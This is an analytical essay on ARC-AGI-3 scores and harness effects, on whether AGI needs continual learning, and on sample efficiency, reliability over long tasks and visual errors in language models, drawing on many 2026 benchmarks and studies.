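ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI in March. Under the changed baseline, the best model at launch scored 0.50%. The early June score in the table comes from an ARC Prize post, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
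| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Early June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

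*Results* doesn't specify which harness each model used, but it reports the higher figure for GPT-6, so the November scores are probably comparable with 99.9% rather than 62.7%.

Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have models that score above about 10% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, a small model from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently become good at the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 without learning to explore, which ARC-AGI-3 requires.

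### What the harness changed

ARC Prize's standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning between requests and condenses it when it gets long. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at the maximum setting. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

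Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that those scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that The Next Web made the same mistake in its launch coverage. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI estimated that Sol would have scored about 30% in the harness that gave Astra 99.9%, so comparing those two scores is also fair. Both comparisons show a very large improvement from one model to the next.

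ARC Prize originally reported only scores achieved with a minimal harness. Chollet argued that elaborate scaffolding contains human intelligence, which the model merely executes. An early trial also supported the policy. Researchers built a harness after studying three public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a version of one unseen game but left it at zero on another.

That argument is much weaker against the adapter, which contains no strategy for the games and uses features available to any developer. It mainly gives the model access to its earlier reasoning, just as the human players could remember theirs. The 99.9% score is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize now reports both scores.

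The spring scores probably also understated what those models could do. Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, but it cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built later. Nvidia may have tailored the harness to the games, so this result is less convincing than the one with the adapter.

### Astra's symbolic notes

ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own. One note in a game with extending arms reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for two mechanisms that Astra labelled by their colour numbers. In another game it recorded "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. Other models had written similar but less precise notes.

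These notes contain a rule that connects an action to a goal, which Opus lacked in cd82. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it run code, Astra went further and wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He added that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that nobody knows the answer. Chollet had likewise argued that intelligence needs both quick pattern recognition and exact, program-like rules. He expected to get both by combining a neural network with a separate search for programs, and founded a company, Ndea, to build such a system. Astra seems to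 show that a language model can write and use such rules itself, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about how Astra works for outsiders to be sure.

### How much does the result prove?

Astra's most impressive result is its efficiency. It beat the median person on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. The median includes only people who completed the level, so on hard levels Astra was compared with the better players.

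However, ARC Prize paid people for solving games, not for using fewer moves, and an extra key press takes almost no effort, so some players probably experimented more than they needed to. It is safer to conclude that Astra learns about as efficiently as people than that it learns twice as efficiently.

Astra was also expensive, at about $342 per game for the 99.9% run. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. People fail more than half the time, so at their success rate on the public games, each game solved by a person costs roughly $35, about a tenth of Astra's cost. The price matters to anyone who wants to use the model, but it is a weak objection to the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games, and prices tend to fall.

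A better objection is that the games test a narrow kind of novelty. ARC Prize itself says they have a tightly bounded format and "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the game registers when the player has won. A lawyer with an unprecedented case has neither advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of competing AGI tests, had already suggested that ARC might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

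These games are also checkable tasks, because a program can tell when a player has won. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them by RLVR, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the grids. ARC Prize tries not to credit systems prepared specially for its test, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data. If Astra had practised on many games that came without instructions, the private games would have been a familiar kind of problem, even though it had never seen those particular games. This is the most serious doubt about the result, and OpenAI could largely resolve it by describing the training.

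Even so, the result refutes the claim that systems built on language models can't discover the rules of an unfamiliar world by exploring it. Astra would not have learned how a particular private game worked from prior practice. The result is much weaker evidence about problems where nobody can define success in advance.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, worries more generally about inferring human-like ability from scores. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She calls AI an "alien intelligence" because it works through mechanisms unlike ours, and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

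Mitchell's cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading unintended cues from its questioners. Psychologists discovered this by testing it with people who didn't know the answers. The colour code that Gemini 3 used may be a similar cue, since a model that recognises a test may have practised for it. Astra's notes are some evidence that it isn't relying on a simple trick, because they describe mechanisms that the games really have. A stronger check would be to change one rule halfway through a game and compare how quickly Astra and people adjust. Mitchell's concern would still apply to any conclusion about other subjects. A person who learns strange games quickly will probably learn other things quickly too, but nobody has established that this is true of Astra.

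### Does the test keep moving?

ARC Prize has released a harder test each time models have mastered, or begun to master, the last one. Critics see this as moving the goalposts, and early claims about the tests partly justify this criticism. In 2019 Chollet wrote that his puzzles could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". When ARC Prize launched its competition in June 2024, it promised that a solution would, at a minimum, open up "a completely new programming paradigm". Models have now solved those puzzles, but ARC Prize says AGI has not arrived.

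The reply is that each version tested a specific limit, and that passing it removed that limit without establishing anything about the others.

| Version | Limit in question | Early AI scores | Models pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Working out a new rule from a few examples | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 | 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combining several rules | Single digits | 92.5% in July 2026 |
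| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring an unfamiliar world and finding the goal | Below 1% | 99.9% in September 2026 |

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that top scores would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its paper calls the gap between AI and people a moving target by definition. In 2019, Chollet responded to the complaint that critics stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. He wrote that people who make this complaint are confusing the process of acquiring a skill with the skill itself.

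This reply succeeds, but it also limits what sceptics can conclude from the tests. A series like this can show that AI has overcome a particular limit, but an unsolved version is not evidence that the next limit is deep. The first test lasted about five years, the second 16 months and the third less than six months.

After Astra's results, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) reports that Knoop thinks the main remaining gap is invention, the ability to come up with new concepts and research programmes, and that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it.

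## Does AGI require learning that continues after training?

Astra learned ARC Prize's games while playing them, but this did not change its weights. Developers do update their models, but in separate stages, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. They collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and release it.

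Between releases, anything a model learns on a job must therefore be kept in its context, the text it can consider at once, or in notes that the harness saves and supplies later. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is searching a separate database for facts from old chats, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Language models lack what researchers call continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended, without loss of earlier skills. A new employee, by contrast, spends the first six months learning things nobody has written down, such as which client prefers a phone call and which figures in the monthly report are unreliable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, employs video editors who gradually learn his tastes and his audience's. He says language models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips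 from a transcript, but he can't help them improve over time as he could a person.

### Why rehearse every skill in advance?

AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that this spending is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is near. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, training them on these skills in advance is pointless. If they won't, AGI isn't imminent, because most jobs require skills that can't be practiced in advance.

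Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply overlooks why laboratories hire people. A person can learn from a few remarks how a particular laboratory prepares its slides, then move on to the next small task, without anyone building a training pipeline for each task.

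One objection is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

The macrophage example is more convincing than the argument about spending, because a company can sensibly pay for Excel practice that will be obsolete in two years if customers want the skill now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Patel another explanation in the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei*. He said developers want enough variety for the model to generalise, rather than coverage of every skill. He compared this to pretraining, where models began to generalise when developers moved from narrow collections of text to a broad sample of the internet.

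Models have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index without learning on the job, but this doesn't settle whether AGI requires such learning. The index covers freelance projects, in which a worker gets a brief, does the work and leaves, so six months of experience in the role would matter much less than in most permanent jobs.

### How new lessons erase old ones

Developers can't simply let a model's weights keep changing, mainly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases some of what the model learned before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

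Suppose a bakery quotes delivery charges using a model with two weights, a and b. The model quotes a for a local delivery and a + b for an out-of-town delivery, and the right prices are £4 and £20. When a quote is wrong, training adjusts the weights used in it by equal amounts until the quote is right.

| Training so far | a | b | Local quote (should be £4) | Out-of-town quote (should be £20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
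| None | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 |
| Local orders | 4 | 0 | £4 | £4 |
| Local orders, then out-of-town orders | 12 | 8 | £12 | £20 |
| Both kinds, alternating many times | 4 | 16 | £4 | £20 |

After training on the local orders, the model's out-of-town quote is £16 too low, so training on the out-of-town orders adds 8 to each weight. This corrects the out-of-town quote but triples the local one. The model could represent both prices, but the out-of-town orders contain nothing that would keep the local quote correct.

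Alternating the two kinds of order halves the local error each round, from £8 to £4 to £2. Developers similarly mix old data with new, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Freezing a and training only b would also get both prices right, but if the local charge later rose to £6, the frozen weight couldn't change. A system that learns continually has to replace outdated knowledge while keeping what is still true, and in a large model the same weights contribute to many skills.

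### Sutton and Javed's case

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Their main argument, as summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is the "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximations. They therefore call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. A larger model might not help, because, as *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* points out, an agent is part of the world and so is limited whatever its capacity.

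This is a good argument that every model goes out of date and that no training set can contain every peculiarity of a particular workplace. But it doesn't show that the updates have to be in the weights, since a written note can also record that a client has changed her mind. The hypothesis also fits some subjects better than others. Arithmetic doesn't change, which may be why synthetic problems have worked so well in mathematics.

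Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method his group developed. The method adds one step to ordinary training: it occasionally resets a few of the network's least useful units to random values, so that some units are always ready to learn.

His group designed this for a different fault, loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on one task after another gradually gets worse at learning new ones. Amii, the Canadian AI institute where Sutton is a fellow, reports that such a network can't even relearn what it has forgotten. *The Plasticity Crisis in Continual Deep Learning* warns that people who confuse the two faults apply the wrong remedy. In the bakery's model, resetting idle units would not stop the out-of-town orders from raising the local price.

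Another of Sutton's ideas, from *The Oak Architecture*, deals with forgetting more directly. Every weight has its own step size, which controls how far one lesson can move it, and the system learns those step sizes too. If the bakery's model had learned to take tiny steps with a, then b would have absorbed nearly all of the £16 and both quotes would have come out about right. When the local charge rose, the model would need to learn to take larger steps with a again. This may well work in much bigger networks, but "totally curable" is still a forecast, because the published experiments on continual backpropagation used networks far smaller than a leading language model.

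### How far can context and notes go?

The simplest substitute for changing the weights is a longer context. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 2 million tokens (pieces of text), or roughly 25 novels. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn within such limits, using 20 text games designed with strange hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each agent played a game five or ten times and could carry its experience forward, but its weights stayed fixed. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game.

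| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Five best student records in each game, averaged | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own harness | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in a general harness | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in the same general harness | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |

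The top row is biased toward people because it uses the best record in each game, selected after the fact. Opus 5.5's best score was above the average of the five best students, and its average score was higher than the best student's. Anthropic's harness added about seven points to Opus 5's best score, so Opus 5.5 might have beaten every student with it. A model with frozen weights can therefore learn about as well as a good student over a few rounds.

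People were better than the agents at changing course after a bad round. They set a personal record in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, which tended to repeat whatever had partly worked. Some models also struggled when the characters or layout changed between rounds but the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per round fell by more than half, although Opus 5's fell by only about a seventh. These results come from ten rounds of a game, which is very different from six months in a job.

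A long job produces more text than any context window can hold, so an agent has to condense its experience or search through it. Condensing can produce misleading lessons. In one game about making gems, a method that turns experience into rules used one failed combination to rule out many others, including one that would have worked. With the Chinese model Kimi K3, feeding in the raw history did at least as well on every measure as four methods of condensing it, though it had no such lead with Opus 5. IBM's *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that compressing memory to a checklist discards most of its value. It also reports that strong models keep improving as guidelines accumulate, while weak ones do better with a small selection. Notes should therefore become a better substitute for learning after training as models improve.

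Companies already sell such systems. In May 2026 Anthropic launched "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns and tidies its stored memories. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents it as a way to build self-improving agents.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how searchable notes affected AI agents' success at handling simulated bank customers' requests. The agents could already search about 700 policy documents. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times its baseline when it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it was given the right answer after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% when it was given answers after failures.

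These gains are less impressive than they sound, because each agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times and, after each failure, was told the exact actions that would have solved the task. Sonnet's 39.7% includes its first attempts, so it must have averaged about 45% on the other three. A bank clerk who had been told the correct steps would probably do better than that when given the same request again. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

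*COUNTERMEM* (2026) provides better evidence of learning because it tests agents on new tasks. Notes from earlier tasks raised average scores by 8.2 to 20.4 points. But with a rival method, scores rose and then fell as the agent worked through more tasks. More experience can make an agent worse if its notes become harder to search or contain bad advice.

Patel doubts that notes can ever be enough. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagined a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each plays once and leaves notes for the next. However long the line, no notes would let the last student play well on the first attempt.

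He is surely right about the saxophone, where most of the skill is hard to put into words. Law and history are less clear. Lawyers and historians write down much of what they know, and a model can read all of it in minutes, yet both professions still train beginners by correcting their work for years. Nobody has tested whether this is because much of their judgement is hard to write down or because people need practice to absorb what a model could use immediately.

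### What happens when the weights do change?

A group from Berkeley compared both approaches in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, using eight different methods. To measure forgetting over K tasks, they used

BWT = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ (R_K,k − R_k,k), summed over k = 1 to K − 1

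where R_i,k is the accuracy on task k after training on task i. A negative result means that the model forgot. For example, if the model scored 80% and 70% on the first two tasks just after learning them, and 60% and 65% after the third, BWT would be (−20 − 5)/2, or −12.5 points.

One method kept rewriting the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Storing what a model learns as text therefore doesn't prevent forgetting, because rewriting the instructions for one task can remove what another task needed.

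The most stable method was self-distillation, in which the model trains on new material while a penalty keeps its answers close to those of its previous version. It was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But it was poor at replacing outdated facts, which the group tested with changes to Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing them, though noisy rewards easily disrupted it. The bakery example involves the same conflict between protecting the old price and changing it.

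Developers do the same thing on a larger scale when they retrain a model and release it again. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so developers can add lessons that apply to all customers to the weights fairly soon. They usually can't add lessons specific to one customer, because all customers share the same weights.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to train only a small set of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to a frozen model. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. An adapter takes up little memory, so each customer can have one, but it can't produce a large change in skill. In the Berkeley experiment, a related method that learned a small component for each task showed little or no steady improvement.

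Giving each customer a full set of weights would be expensive. Patel estimates that running a model like DeepSeek V3 efficiently requires producing more than 2,400 streams of text at once, and that someone running a personal copy might pay over 100 times as much for computing. A large company could afford this, but a small law firm probably couldn't.

The most ambitious remedy is a design that learns while it runs. Google's Titans has a small memory module that updates its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's HOPE has layers that change at different speeds. Its largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that HOPE's designers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The Berkeley group tested a method that updates weights during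 use, but the method reset after every input and did not steadily get better at new tasks.

Continual learning already works in some narrow industrial settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used data from 25 product configurations that Bosch introduced over five years. Models that learned each new configuration while retaining the old ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods. But predicting when a machine will fail is only one kind of task, with a definite outcome, while an office job involves hundreds of kinds of tasks.

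### Could context and retraining be enough?

Amodei told Patel that broad training plus learning within a long context "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". A million words would take a person days or weeks to read, and he regards making contexts even longer as an engineering problem. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further in Interconnects. He predicts that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

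Amodei's best evidence is programming. Anthropic's engineers don't complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company, because it can read the whole codebase at the start of a task. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete record of what a worker needs to know, and that few other jobs have such a record. They disagree mainly about how much of a job anyone can write down. Patel's point may weaken with time, because companies could record more if that let them use AI.

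A reader of Patel's December essay suggested considering all of a company's agents together instead of a single agent. Thousands of copies could report which skills they find difficult, build environments for practicing them, and train the next version in those environments. Even if this took 1,000 times as much data as a person needs, the group might learn a new job faster than a person does. The reader admitted that the group couldn't learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

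Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the most confident forecast, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei was more careful, saying in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". In February 2026 he saw "a good chance" of solving it within "the next year or two". Patel also asked him when an AI that had worked with Patel for six months would be as good as a human editor who had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds.

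Amodei's forecasts therefore run to 2028 and 2029 and can't be scored yet. Douglas's forecast is nearly due and looks wrong, because no leading company appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights keep updating from its daily work. It could still hold if models that keep better notes count as a satisfying solution. Patel's forecast has been more accurate so far. He predicted that in 2026 the companies would probably release something they called continual learning, that this would be real progress, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Anthropic's Dreaming fits the first part fairly well, whether or not the company calls it continual learning.

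### How much data does a learner need?

Sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill, is a separate problem from learning after training. A model could keep learning after training and still need far too many examples of each new skill.

Models need far more text than people do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. A large model might be trained on 10 trillion words, about 45,000 times as many.

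That comparison leaves out what people learn by seeing, touching and acting, and the structure that evolution gave their brains. A model starts from random numbers, so Amodei places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. The model also learns far more subjects than any person. Amodei points out that it knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronic filters, and someone who had read only 220 million words wouldn't know all that. These points shrink the gap but probably don't remove it, since people quickly learn even recent inventions such as programming, as Sutskever observes.

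When a trained model starts a new job, how efficiently it learns matters more than how much pretraining it needed. The gap between models and people is much smaller here, at least in games. Li and colleagues' agents improved nearly as fast as the best students, and Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 also suggests a smaller gap. But the games gave clear and immediate feedback, which a junior lawyer rarely gets.

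Copying a trained model makes its inefficient learning matter less for common skills. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person but the developer then runs 100,000 copies, the practice per copy is a hundredth of a person's. Notes can also be copied from one model to another. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the notes Sonnet 5 had built up, Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 points, though Sonnet gained only 6.6 points from Mistral's notes.

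Copying helps much less with local or rare skills. Suppose a biologist can learn to recognize her laboratory's macrophages from 50 slides. A model that needed 1,000 times as many would require 50,000, and the laboratory doesn't have that many, no matter how many other laboratories might use the model. Similarly, there may be only a few comparable cases for a constitutional crisis or a company's decision to enter a new market. In these subjects a model has to reason well from little evidence, as a competent person does.

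### Six months in one post

Giving an agent one job for six months could test whether it learns like an employee. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes strict conditions for such a test: nobody tells the system when its task changes, nobody resets it or undoes the consequences of its actions, and it keeps learning throughout.

An employer could run the trial with a newly hired person and two agents built on the same model. Both agents would keep notes, and one would also update its weights. After six months, all three would do new tasks from the same job, along with some from the first month to check for forgetting. A fresh copy of the model would do them too, with access to the company's files but none of the experience. People who know the job would grade the work without knowing who had done it.

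If the agent with notes did no better than the fresh copy, it would have learned nothing useful in six months. If it matched the person, AGI would not need weights that keep changing, at least for that job. If only the agent with changing weights kept up with the person, Patel's saxophone argument would apply to office work too. The trial would have to cover several professions, since a programmer's experience is easier to write down than a negotiator's.

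Nobody appears to have published a trial like this for a leading model. One difficulty is that developers now release new versions so often that the model would be out of date before the six months ended. The employer should therefore also give the notes to the newest version halfway through, because a company that can switch to a better agent every two months may not care whether the old one was still learning.

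## Are poor vision, inconsistency and little physical experience lasting obstacles?

A model that learned a job as fast as a person would still be hard to trust if it miscounted the boxes in a photograph or got routine steps wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such mistakes by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

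The questions form 136 groups, each with four versions of the same task. The ordinary score is the share of individual answers that are correct. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models had ordinary scores of 96% to 98%, but their strict scores averaged 86%.

| Model | Ordinary score | Strict score | Strict score, vision questions |
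|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbol puzzles, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

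In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one asked. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This fault is rarer but more worrying for reasoning, because a lawyer who made the same mistake would apply the usual rule even when the facts of the case made it irrelevant.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

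Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. The scores therefore reflect known weak spots, and the tested models would presumably do better on a random sample of easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, but newer models can have the same weaknesses as earlier ones. Fifteen of the 18 failed one version of a spatial puzzle.

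The selection favoured people, too. Four people tried the main version of each task, and Kelly and colleagues dropped tasks that fewer than three of them solved. This filter and an audit for flawed questions raised a single person's accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%. The best models still scored higher. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each of the four versions, and mistakes were independent, that person would get all four right 68% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra got all four right more than 92% of the time, even when it had to do so four times in a row. The comparison is rough because the people worked without calculators and answered only once, but it suggests that the best models make mistakes less often than people do. People were worst at arithmetic and logic and best with pictures, and the reverse was true of the models.

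Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) filtered the questions in *HumanSightBench* more strictly. They kept visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that models had mastered. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the remaining questions within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Such a test is good for locating a weakness but can't show how often it matters in ordinary use.

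The weakness is also shrinking fast. In January 2026, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues) reported that the best model scored 49.7% on tasks such as following a line through a tangle, compared with 94.1% for adults. That autumn, Astra's strict vision score on Humanity's First Exam rose by 16 points from one version to the next, and Fable's rose by 32. Each of those scores has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 13 points, so the exact gains are uncertain, but they are too large to be due to chance.

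### Small errors in long work

Consistency matters most in long tasks, where one mistake can spoil everything after it. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, makes its mistakes independently and never notices them, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to show that the longest task such an agent completes with probability s is ln s / ln p steps.

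| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a benchmark of single questions, but it lets an agent do jobs ten times as long.

Checking each step has the same effect. If an agent that is 99% reliable per step catches nine of every ten errors and redoes those steps, its error rate falls from 1% to about 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

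An agent can also repeat each step and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a task into single steps and sampled answers to each until one led by a set number of votes. If each sample is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a lead of eight votes would complete a million steps without error about 98% of the time, using around ten samples per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

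But voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of Kelly and colleagues' questions right on a single try, 97.9% right at least once in four tries, and 97.5% right all four times. Nearly all its errors were therefore on questions it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model failed on every attempt.

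Real agents don't fail at an exactly constant rate. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The tasks it completes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a bigger difference, a factor of four to six. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

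*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure each hour, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. In the first hour, 30% of runs fail. In the second hour, 24% of the remaining runs fail, and in the third, 19%, because a smaller share of the remaining runs are hard tasks. The agent hasn't become more reliable within a task, so the falling rate is weak evidence that agents recover well from mistakes.

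*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found that the reliability of reasoning models had improved, but more slowly than their accuracy. Larger models were often less consistent from one run to the next than smaller ones. Humanity's First Exam suggests that the leading models have improved a lot since then, at least on short questions.

Inconsistency alone doesn't put a model below human level in reasoning. People make careless mistakes too, which is why firms have proofreaders and second signatures. How much inconsistency matters depends on whether someone catches the mistakes. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean does this. In open-ended work the model often has to catch its own mistakes, and the systems that Epoch and Kapoor's team tested reviewed their own work too leniently. Developers can therefore largely solve the problem in checkable work, but it is harder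 to solve in law or strategy, where catching mistakes requires the same judgement that is hard to train.

### What happens to a picture inside a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, so a developer has to turn a picture into something similar. The usual method has three stages:

1. Software cuts the picture into small squares, called patches.
2. A network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers describing what is there.
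3. A smaller network, the connector, converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words.

Detail can disappear at each stage. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude's patches are 28 by 28 pixels, and their number is limited. Older Claude models shrank a 3,840 by 2,160 photograph to 14% of its pixels, while models from Claude 4.7 onwards keep 45%. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 30,000 of them, enough for the same photograph at full size. Higher resolution helps with small print but can't fully solve the problem, since both companies still warn that their models may count objects only approximately.

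The connector loses information as well. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's output from the connector's. The model tended to answer questions wrongly about the parts of a picture that were hardest to reconstruct. Some connectors also compress the encoder's output, such as the one in the open model Qwen2.5-VL, which merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one.

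But most errors may come later, when the language model fails to use what it has received. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which two open models gave the wrong colour, material or shape for an object. Using a simple classifier, the researchers estimated that the models' internal numbers contained the right answer in 84% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's. Making a model pay more attention to the object corrected twice as many of these errors as of those where the classifier did not find the right answer. Both models are small and old, so the proportions may be quite different in Astra or Fable.

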